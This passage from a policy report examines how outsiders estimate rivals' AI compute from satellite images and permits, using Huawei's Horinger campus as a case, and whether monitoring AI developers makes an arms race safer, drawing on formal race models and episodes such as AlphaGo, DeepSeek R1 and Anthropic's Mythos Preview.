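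The errors can be large. Based on manufacturers' specifications alone, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate. In practice, the estimates have been between 77 and 118 percent of figures from other evidence, but Epoch AI had used some of those figures to adjust its model, so the match is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For Abilene, that would mean a range of about 590 to 1,150 megawatts, although having six sources should narrow it. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another causes larger errors. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

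### How much of the world's compute the database covers

The database began in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which held about 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the share at 44 percent across 86 sites by September 2026, and at 46 percent on 3 December. Tripling the share in about a year is impressive because companies were adding chips very quickly. But the latest figure is uncertain, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

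The researchers calculate coverage from estimates of how many AI chips have been sold worldwide. Because sales figures include chips whose location nobody knows, they also give a rough upper limit on how many chips a rival has. Finding data centers one at a time can't provide that limit.

Researchers' coverage of data centers is best in the United States, mainly because an American data center normally needs an air quality permit for its diesel generators, and local governments often post the permit documents online. A permit can list the number and size of the generators, the planned buildings and the owner before construction is far along. In many other countries, researchers can't find such documents, so they depend more on satellite images, which reveal little about planned buildings. Researchers also miss smaller sites in every country. For example, Amazon's standard data centers have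 no obvious cooling fans outside, though one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

China's AI infrastructure is especially hard to measure. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, note that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centers files no annual report with American regulators, several of the largest landlords have never listed their shares, and most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. By comparison, the highest American forecast of Soviet missiles in August 1960 was three and a half times the lowest. Everlyn and colleagues put Chinese capacity at over 24 gigawatts and American capacity at 56, counting data centers of every kind.

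### The Horinger study

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a large data center campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use the campus to examine how far behind China is in computing power.

The satellite images showed that builders had demolished villages to make way for three groups of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The northern group had few cooling towers, so it probably didn't hold powerful AI chips. Four of the other buildings looked complete, with enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Three of these four seemed to be running by August 2026. At one, vapour seemed to be rising from a cooling tower. Some fans had left coloured ghosts in the images, which suggested they were turning, and cars stood outside another building.

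Cottier and Bye inferred everything about the chips. They took estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assumed that chips go into service four months after sale, and concluded that the three buildings held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C performs about three quarters as well as an H100, so the total is equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

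The result also depends on how full the buildings are. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the power in use at only 170 megawatts because it leaves out the fourth building and assumes that about 76 percent of the racks hold equipment. That percentage was reported for the wider district, and the researchers did not observe it themselves. If all the racks in the three buildings were full, they would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

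These uncertainties hardly affect the comparison with the United States. The world's largest AI data center by compute, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or 14 times the estimate for Horinger. Even the top of the range for Horinger is 13 percent of Colossus 2's total. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach about 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

### Should the result calm Washington?

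An official who feared that Huawei would soon catch up with Nvidia should find this reassuring. One site is not enough to show that Huawei is behind, and Horinger isn't the largest in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at another campus in Inner Mongolia and projects 388,000 by the third quarter of 2027. But the production figures support the same conclusion. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together they would provide about 690,000 H100-equivalents, well below Colossus 2 alone.

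Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if the company smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. An upper limit like this could reassure planners who assume the worst.

But the limit applies only to Huawei, and Chinese companies use other chips too. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute. Most of that comes from Chinese chips and from computers that Chinese companies use remotely through the cloud, but legal imports and smuggling also contribute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, nearly nine times the power in use at Horinger. By Epoch AI's figures, Abilene gets about two and a half times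 as much compute from each watt as Horinger does. An official worried mainly about smuggling would learn little from the Horinger study.

An official's response to the gap also depends on what they think caused it. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag to American export controls. A large gap could therefore be a reason to relax, or to tighten the controls because they seem to work. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* described Washington in December 2026 as facing a choice between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls.

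### Compute and capability

Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier of AI model development, even though it has only about an eighth of the world's compute. A country can evidently lag far behind in chips but less so in what its models can do.

One possible reason is that better methods can achieve the same performance with less computing. Chips also improve, and both improvements can together lower the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, or standard test.

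Suppose, for illustration, that this cost falls 13-fold in a year and that a task takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today. If better methods accounted for the whole fall, after a year the task would take about 7,700 H100-equivalents. If methods and hardware contributed equally, by a factor of 3.6 each, it would take about 28,000. The compute needed to train a model might fall at a different rate from the compute needed to run one. But if costs fell at close to this rate, an accurate estimate of a rival's compute would become a poor guide to its capabilities within a year or two.

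How much this matters depends on what the rival fears. If the United States wants to stay ahead of China, and both countries learn the same methods, a 14-fold advantage in compute may remain about as useful as before. But if the United States fears a particular ability, such as breaking into military networks, falling compute requirements could make that ability possible at smaller and smaller sites, which researchers are most likely to miss.

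Some important work already needs few chips. Post-training, which adjusts a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, can greatly change what the model is good at. According to Tom's Hardware, a group that includes Huawei reported post-training a 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek model on a cluster of at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. A thousand chips is less than 1 percent of the number at Horinger.

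### What the buildings don't show

Outsiders cannot use satellite images to detect a new training method or a finished but unreleased model, or to tell whether a site's latest training run produced a breakthrough or failed. They can test public models, but a developer may be using a better one internally for months before anyone else hears of it.

Outsiders often don't know who uses the chips either. Epoch AI says only that ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses those at the VNET campus. Cloud companies rent chips to AI developers, and the terms for a particular data center are often secret. Chinese companies may also train models abroad, so even a complete list of China's data centers would not show everything its developers can do.

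A photograph cannot show whether chips are training new models or answering users' questions (inference). DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the project, reports that the company wants them for inference and has no current plans to use them for training. Washington would probably worry less about inference chips than about a new training cluster of the same size, but to tell which one this is, it would have to trust those sources or find its own.

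Military use is the hardest part of an AI program for outsiders to see. Before selling Iran a satellite, a Chinese satellite company used just 16 Nvidia A800 chips to train AI to spot military equipment, Shilov (2026) reports in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*. Sixteen chips fit in a couple of servers, which no satellite search would find.

### Whether a superintelligence project would stand out

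These problems also affect the transparency–security trade-off, which Coe and Vaynman used to explain why arms control is rare. In a 2023 paper, Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe argued that the trade-off depends on two properties of a technology. One is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If this is hard, they need to look more closely. The other is how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. An inspector checking a widely used technology is likely to see other secrets too.

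Past negotiations fit this scheme fairly well.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: treaties, with satellites doing much of the checking | Warships between the world wars: treaties without inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel production: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite weapons from the 1970s: no treaty |

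Long-range missiles were once hard to tell apart from civilian rockets. When talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. By the early 1970s, its missiles stood in silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. This clearer difference, along with better satellites, helped the later SALT talks succeed.

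During talks on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviet Union repeatedly asked for a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also damage it. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. Inspections might have helped, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that they could expose sensitive information about other American space systems.

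AI in general looks more like the shuttle than the missile silo. The same chips can run a customer service system or analyse pictures of air bases, and businesses and armed forces both use them widely. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this and think arms control for all AI is unlikely to succeed.

Katzke and Futerman make an exception for projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks. They think such a project would need the very largest data centers, which would set it apart from most civilian AI, and would have few links to the rest of the economy until it succeeded. A state could protect other secrets by keeping the training chips away from chips that its armed forces use. Rivals can already photograph the construction, so letting them do so reveals nothing new. They conclude that the trade-off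 could be mild.

They also argue that monitoring need not be perfect. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. By the same calculation as for the security dilemma, a state does better by holding back as long as the chance that its rival is racing is below about 89 percent, so even crude monitoring would be enough.

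This result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for holding back alone. The paper starts by assuming that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which would leave a state that held back alone at its rival's mercy. If that outcome were worth −50, restraint would be better only while p was below about 14 percent, and a state would want much better evidence that its rival wasn't racing. Katzke and Futerman can reply that a race might end in war or in a superintelligence that nobody controls, so racing should also be worth far less than 1. Lowering that payoff would make restraint attractive again at higher values of p. The case for light monitoring therefore depends on a race being nearly as bad as losing one, which this calculation can't establish.

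The claim that a superintelligence project would stand out also looks weaker than it did in 2024. The largest data centers now belong to companies such as Amazon, SpaceX and Oracle, and Epoch AI notes that sites like these may run experiments, train models and serve customers. Size narrows the search to a few dozen buildings but doesn't show which of them, if any, houses a superintelligence project. To find out, an inspector would probably have to examine what the chips are doing, and might then see customers' data, trade secrets or military work.

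Photographs could still help to check an agreement that limited the size of data centers, because they show size better than anything else. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* treats them as one of several methods for monitoring AI agreements. Katzke and Futerman would add whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls on chips. They also concede in a footnote that control would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the compute needed. Better algorithms are the greater worry for outside analysts, because that change could happen without any new construction.

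## Whether knowing a rival's progress makes an AI race safer

Besides war or an arms build-up, a race to develop AI creates the risk that a developer will skip safety work to get ahead and cause a disaster that harms everyone, including itself. Researchers have built formal models of this choice since 2013. Knowing a rival's progress makes a disaster more likely in some models and less likely in others, partly because researchers mean different things by progress.

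### When the highest score always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

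A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know both teams' capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the laggard must set its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety level is s, winning is worth about s − Δ to the laggard and losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e measures how much worse losing is than winning. The laggard gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1. With e = 1, a leader that is ahead by 0.9 chooses a safety level of 0.9, and the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If the lead is only 0.1, the leader chooses 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent.

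A team that knows only its own capability can't tell whether its rival's is close. Strong teams expect to win anyway, so they take more care, while weak teams take more risks. But a weak team wins only if the other team is weak too, which is less common than two teams being close. The next table applies the paper's formulas to two teams with e = 1. A higher μ means that capability matters more relative to cutting corners.

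| μ | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". It doesn't always apply. For example, if e and μ are both 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when teams know both capabilities and 78 percent when each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams share more of what they know when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot, and otherwise keep it private. They add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

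The safest case, in which teams don't even know their own capability, is hard to bring about on purpose. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to this case, because nobody knew which approach would work. Developers who can test their models on standard benchmarks now know much more about their own capability.

### When luck can beat a lead

That model assumes that a team with even a tiny lead is certain to win, leaving no room for luck in research. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops this assumption and reaches a different conclusion about whether knowing a rival's progress makes a race safer.

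Two states race to build a powerful and dangerous technology. State 1 has capability x₁ and safety s₁, and its performance is k₁ = x₁ − s₁. Its chance of winning is

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

Decisiveness, m, measures how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At m = 0, both sides are equally likely to win, whatever their performance. The table shows how often a side with a lead of 0.1 wins at higher values of m.

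| Decisiveness (m) | Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% |
| 6 | 64.6% |
| 10 | 73.1% |
| 50 | 99.3% |

If P₁ and P₂ are the two states' chances of winning, state 1's expected payoff is

s₁P₁ + (1 − η)s₂P₂

The first term is its gain from winning safely. The second is its smaller gain if its rival wins safely, where η is enmity, written as e above.

Suppose two equally capable states have both chosen a safety level of 0.9, and η is 0.9. Each expects a payoff of about 0.50. If state 1 cuts its safety to 0.8, it gains a performance lead of 0.1. At m = 1, its payoff falls to 0.46 because the added risk outweighs a tiny improvement in its odds. At m = 50, its payoff rises to 0.80, so it lowers its safety. State 2 has the same incentive, and both keep cutting. When two equally capable states know they are equal, the model predicts that each will choose a safety level of 2/(ηm),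 capped at 1. With η = 0.9, this is 1 when m = 1, 0.44 when m = 5 and 0.04 when m = 50.

A known gap in capability makes the race safer. The next table solves the model for m = 5 and η = 1.

| Gap in capability | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 70% | 45% |
| 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 80% | 15% |

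The risk falls here because the leader can be careful and still usually win, not because the laggard becomes more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is consistent with this, although its main findings came from exploratory analysis and its race was short and simple.

Knowing the gap therefore makes a race safer only if the trailing state's carelessness can do no harm once it has lost. Emery-Xu and colleagues also study races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, and find that both states then spend less on safety. AI may be closer to this case, since a company that comes second can still release its model.

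### Why decisiveness changes the effect of information

In this model, making capabilities public leads states that learn they are far apart to compete less dangerously, but leads states that learn they are close to cut corners on safety. Which effect is larger on average depends on m. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example with μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6, and private information is safer above that.

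The reason is that public information is most dangerous when two states know they are nearly even, which is also when a small lead changes their odds the most. When m falls, cutting corners improves those odds much less, so both states quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability expects its rival to be some distance ahead or behind. Its odds don't change much at first when m falls, so it becomes more careful more slowly. Meanwhile, luck lets weak, careless states win more often.

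Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the close race with Sputnik. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program low priority because his government underestimated Soviet progress. He sped it up after the Soviet launch in October 1957, and the United States launched a satellite in January 1958 after a failed attempt in December. Their example of a large gap hidden by secrecy is the missile gap, when the United States wrongly thought it was behind and built missiles quickly. Both cases show that beliefs about a rival can change the pace of a program, but not that anyone took less care with safety, which is what the model is about.

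Nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are still searching for an idea that works and high when they are improving one. They think decisiveness rose during the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it was spending heavily to build one.

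Decisiveness is probably high if AI developers can win mainly by running known methods on more chips, and probably lower if the next advance depends on an idea nobody has had yet. This is a problem for anyone who publishes estimates of AI compute, because the estimates are the best guide to who will win when extra compute reliably brings success. In this model, that is also when news of a close race does the most harm.

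### News that a rival has stopped

The states in these models choose their level of safety only once and can't respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a race that unfolds over time, in which the important news is that a rival has stopped. It starts from a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that he would prefer a slowdown that included everyone, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

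Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Better technology raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and they keep earning from what they have built.

If the danger is high enough, each firm would like to stop as long as the other does too. This is easy when each can see immediately that the other has stopped, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see it and follow.

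When the news takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first loses ground while its rival continues, and the disaster may still happen. If one unit of time is a year, racing for a year would carry a 63 percent chance of disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example. Payoffs below are in years of current profit.

| What happens | Value to a firm |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| It stops first, and the rival finds out after a year on average | 4.7 |
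| Both race until a disaster | 1.18 |
| It stops and the rival never does | 0.74 |

If detection took more than 15 years on average, stopping first would be worth less than racing. Both firms could then keep racing, because neither would gain by stopping alone, and a disaster would eventually be certain. Fifteen years is a very long delay, but the danger in this example is also very high. If a year of racing carried a 45 percent chance of disaster instead, the limit would be seven years.

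Fast detection rules out endless racing between firms that trust each other to be rational. They still don't stop at once, because each would rather stop second and keep gaining on its rival until it learns that the rival has stopped. But the extra distance they race is at most roughly proportional to the average detection delay, so faster detection lowers that limit.

### When faster detection makes things worse

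Now suppose each firm fears that its rival might never stop, whatever it sees. A rational rival would also stop once it learned that the firm had stopped. Trust is the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational.

The firms can both stop at an agreed moment, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Fast detection makes it easier for one firm to stop first, because the other can respond sooner. But it makes stopping together harder. Each firm is tempted to continue past the agreed moment until it has proof that the other has stopped, and it loses little by waiting if the proof comes quickly.

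The next table applies the paper's formulas to the same example, with trust at 8.3 percent.

| Average time to detect a stop | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result when trust is 8.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 7.3% | 25.9% | The firms may stop together or race forever |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% | They race forever |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% | One may stop and the other follow |

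At this level of trust, rivals can no longer stop together once average detection time falls below about 2.3 years, but stopping first isn't worthwhile until it falls below about seven months. Better monitoring that brings detection time between those two points therefore leaves them without a workable way to end the race.

Even then, the probability that two rational firms race forever in the model could be as high as 90 percent if detection takes six months, or about 30 percent if it is instant.

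In this example, this happens only when trust is between about 7 and 12 percent, which means the firms are almost sure their rival will never stop. For firms with more trust, faster detection never rules out stopping. Other numbers would shift the range, and Fudenberg and Koh don't claim that theirs describe real AI companies. But the result is a reason not to assume that a modest improvement in monitoring must help.

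### Pausing and hidden models

The assumption that a firm stops forever is hard to apply to AI companies, which could pause and start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes firms that can do so. In its model, safety research advances at a steady speed, and a disaster can happen only when the most advanced firm's technology is ahead of that research. The firms can avoid all risk by "pacing", or advancing no faster than safety research.

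A rival sees a firm's internal models only when the firm releases them, after a fixed delay. During that delay, the firm can secretly return to full speed. By the time the rival notices and responds, the firm has a lasting lead, and the longer the delay, the larger the lead.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety research moves at half a firm's top speed and that firms discount future profits at 30 percent a year. A year at top speed raises a firm's profits at a rate of 20 percent and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 percent. Suppose also that the risk is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. The model then gives these limits.

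| Yearly rate of disaster when ahead of safety | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| 4% | No lag is short enough |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 12% | Any lag |

Learning about a rival's hidden models sooner helps only in the middle of this table, where the firms are moderately worried about a disaster. Firms that are less worried race even when they can see everything, while very worried firms can hold back without seeing much. A short lag makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing remains a possible outcome at every lag in the table.

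Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests AI models, could work inside the companies and report on their progress. That would shorten the lag, but the companies would have to agree to it, so it is closer to inspection than to unilateral exposure.

### Warnings that also reveal progress

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models how a company that learns its own AI system is dangerous decides whether to tell anyone. One of the paper's motivating cases is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model had found serious flaws in widely used software.

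In the model, a laboratory finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish a warning. Defenders then take precautions, such as fixing the software. The warning includes no performance figures, but a rival can still infer that the laboratory is probably far along, because dangerous capabilities turn up more often in advanced projects. The rival may then speed up its own research.

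The model has six main quantities:

- q is the chance that a laboratory with a dangerous finding is advanced.
- u is how likely the rival must think this is before it speeds up. It already includes the rival's greater fear of an accident after the warning.
- K_H and K_L are what an advanced and a less advanced laboratory lose if the rival speeds up.
- b is the laboratory's benefit from warning.
- C is the highest possible cost of preparing a warning. Each laboratory's actual cost falls somewhere between 0 and C by chance.

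If q is no higher than u, a warning never makes the rival speed up. If q is higher, Ding's formula for the probability that it does is

x = b / b†, up to a maximum of 1

where

b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L) / (q − u)

If q = 0.6, u = 0.4, K_H = 2, K_L = 1 and b = 1, with C above 3 as the model requires, then b† = 2 + (0.4 × 0.4 × 1) / 0.2 = 2.8, and x = 1/2.8 ≈ 0.36. A warning therefore makes the rival speed up about 36 percent of the time.

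The rival's response to a warning is uncertain because neither never speeding up nor always speeding up would be stable. If the rival never sped up, advanced and less advanced laboratories would warn equally often. There would then be a 60 percent chance that a laboratory that sent a warning was advanced, which is above the 40 percent threshold, so the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always sped up, an advanced laboratory would lose 2 by sending a warning and a less advanced one would lose 1, so neither would have a reason to send one.

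Advanced laboratories warn 36 percent of the time, less than half as often as the others. This lowers the chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory to 40 percent, the point at which the rival is indifferent between its responses. The same numbers also allow an equilibrium in which nobody warns, because everyone expects a warning to make the rival speed up. Ding rules it out with a standard but fairly demanding test of what the rival could reasonably believe.

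Rewarding laboratories for issuing warnings also speeds up the race. If the reward, b, rises from 1 to 2, laboratories warn more often, but each warning makes the rival speed up 71 percent of the time. The share of warnings from advanced laboratories stays at 40 percent. An official who looked only at the published warnings would see more of them from the same mix of laboratories, and could miss that the race had become faster.

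A confidential channel to defenders works better. Suppose using it gives the laboratory a benefit of 0.9, compared with 1 for a public warning, perhaps because it reaches fewer defenders. An advanced laboratory will accept the smaller benefit to avoid alerting its rival, unless a public warning is very unlikely to alert it. In equilibrium, the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls from 36 to 5 percent.

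### When someone else publishes the danger

Ding's 36 percent applies to a laboratory that chooses to speak. If an authority instead picks a report at random from all dangerous findings, the laboratory's choice plays no part. The rival then infers a 60 percent chance that the laboratory is advanced, so it speeds up every time.

The difference can determine whether publication reduces risk. In one of Ding's examples, defenders' precautions lower the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points and a faster rival raises it by 4. If we combine those effects with the numbers above, a voluntary warning lowers the risk by about 1.6 points on average, while a randomly chosen report raises it by 1 point.

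A dangerous finding published by an independent tester is closer to the random report, because the laboratory can't hold it back. This is an inference, since Ding doesn't model outside testers and they don't choose AI systems at random. If a system is already on the market, a rival can test it and may already know how advanced it is, so publishing the finding would alert defenders while revealing little to the rival about progress. A leak about an unreleased system would reveal far more.

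Ding also assumes that the rival still has time to catch up. If the laboratory's lead were too large to overcome, news of its progress would discourage the rival instead. That situation resembles the large gap in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

### Level, stopping and hazard

These models involve three kinds of information about a rival: how far it has got, whether it has stopped, and whether it has found something dangerous. Third parties can supply some of each kind, but rarely in the form the models assume.

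Outside estimates work best for gauging a rival's level of progress, at least as far as it depends on compute, but they are rough and can miss unreleased models. Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., by contrast, assume that public information is exact and reaches everyone.

Those two papers also compare risk averaged over every possible gap, which makes sense for a rule chosen in advance. But an analyst who has a finding already knows roughly how large the gap is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, publishing evidence of a large gap should make the race safer, and evidence of a small gap should make it more dangerous. The size of the gap between the United States and China depends on what one measures. A report on Huawei's data centers might make the race safer, while a report on Chinese models, which lag much less, might make it more dangerous.

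Outsiders can report less about whether a company has stopped. They could see an abandoned building site or a dismantled data center, perhaps within days, but not whether a company had stopped training new models on chips it already had. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a report that a firm has stopped is always true. If a false report persuaded a firm to stop while its rival raced on, the firm would get the worst outcome in the example, worth 0.74.

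It is easier to show that a rival hasn't stopped than that it has. If companies had agreed to limit the size of their data centers, pictures of a new one under construction could reveal a violation long before anyone trained a model there. In the pacing model, that would shorten the time a firm could race undetected, which makes restraint easier to sustain. This is probably the strongest argument in these papers for watching a rival without its consent, but it applies only to progress that needs new buildings.

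Outsiders have the hardest time finding hazards in unreleased models, because they need access to the model or a source inside the company. If they did find a hazard, Ding's results suggest telling defenders about it confidentially first.

### Attack, espionage and politics

In all these models, a developer that falls behind can only try harder, take more risks or give up. Real rivals have other choices, such as spying. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two, but they leave espionage to future work. If a published report shows a lagging developer which laboratory to steal from, that developer may close the gap that made the race safe.

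The models also treat each state or company as a single decision-maker with fixed aims, but publicity can change those aims. Suppose two states know they are equally capable, with m at 5 and η at 0.6. Each chooses a safety level of 0.67. If news coverage makes losing more politically painful, raising η to 0.9, each state's safety level falls to 0.44, even though neither has learned anything about the other.

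The most serious omission is probably the possibility of attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how a state might respond if it feared that a rival's AI project would give the rival lasting dominance. The state could begin with espionage, then secretly sabotage training runs or chip factories, and eventually attack openly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a system of mutual threats like this would be more stable if countries could see each other's progress. It also points out that weak security would make that progress easier to see but would also make the models easier to steal.

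In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a large, well-known lead is the safest situation because the leader can take its time and the laggard has little hope of catching up. But if the laggard could sabotage the leader, a larger published lead might give it more reason to do so.

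## How rivals have reacted to news of AI progress

Formal models of AI races assume that news of a rival's progress changes how hard a developer races. In practice, companies and governments seldom explain why they sped up, and many were already speeding up when the news came. A reaction is better evidence of racing if it came quickly and departed from an earlier plan, or if the people who decided on it gave the news as their reason.

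Of the seven episodes below, four began with a developer's announcement and three with exposure by someone else.

| What became known | Revealed by | Main response | Already under way? | Type of response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats a Go champion, March 2016 | Developer | China's AI plan, July 2017 | Partly | Competitive |
| DeepSeek's R1 model, January 2025 | Developer | OpenAI releases; US chip limits in April | Mostly | Mainly competitive |
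| Mythos Preview finds software flaws, April 2026 | Developer, after a leak | Software repairs; Chinese cyber programs | Partly | Both |
| Supposed breakthrough in mathematics, September 2026 | Exposure by rumour | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort, the same day | The model was, the effort wasn't | Competitive |
| Planned data centers in Xinjiang, July 2025 | Exposure by Bloomberg | None that can be traced | – | – |
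| Alleged copying of Claude, February 2026 | Exposure by a rival company | Blocked accounts; calls for tighter US controls | Partly | Both |
| Weaknesses in cryptography, December 2026 | Developers | Faster switch to newer standards | Yes, but it sped up | Defensive |

### AlphaGo and DeepSeek

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. By one widely repeated count, more than 280 million people in China watched. In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times that the match had been a kind of Sputnik moment for China.

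But the State Council had listed AI among its priorities for the internet economy in July 2015, eight months before the match. The Obama administration also published an AI strategy in October 2016, which gave Chinese planners another reason to write one. Chinese researchers can't have learned much from the match about how AlphaGo worked, because DeepMind had described the method in *Nature* that January. The match probably affected politicians more, making the plan more urgent and ambitious than it would otherwise have been.

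Americans were the ones reacting after 20 January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and coding, and DeepSeek published the model and an account of its training. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump described R1 as a wake-up call for American industry.

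That day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, but Altman had said three days before R1 appeared that it was a couple of weeks away. Trump announced the $500 billion Stargate data center project the day after R1's release, but construction had been under way at its first site, in Abilene, since 2024. OpenAI does seem to have been reacting to R1 in early February, when it began showing users more of o3-mini's reasoning, as R1 already did.

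In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences to export the H20 to China, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. Officials had been considering this before DeepSeek released its R1 model. In July the government said it would allow the sales, so if R1 did lead to tighter controls on the H20, they lasted about three months. The US Navy and several states also took the defensive step of barring staff from using DeepSeek's app.

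R1 may itself have been a reaction to OpenAI's o1. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and said it had trained the model to reason, but it hid the full reasoning from users, partly to keep competitors from copying it. DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. OpenAI's research chief later said that DeepSeek had independently found some of the same core ideas. DeepSeek had published related work on mathematical reasoning in early 2024, so o1 probably didn't start DeepSeek's effort, though it did show that the approach worked.

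### The Mythos Preview warning

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Anthropic kept the model from the public but gave access to a group of large companies and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. For many flaws that had no fix yet, it published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint it could later use to prove what it had known, without revealing the flaw.

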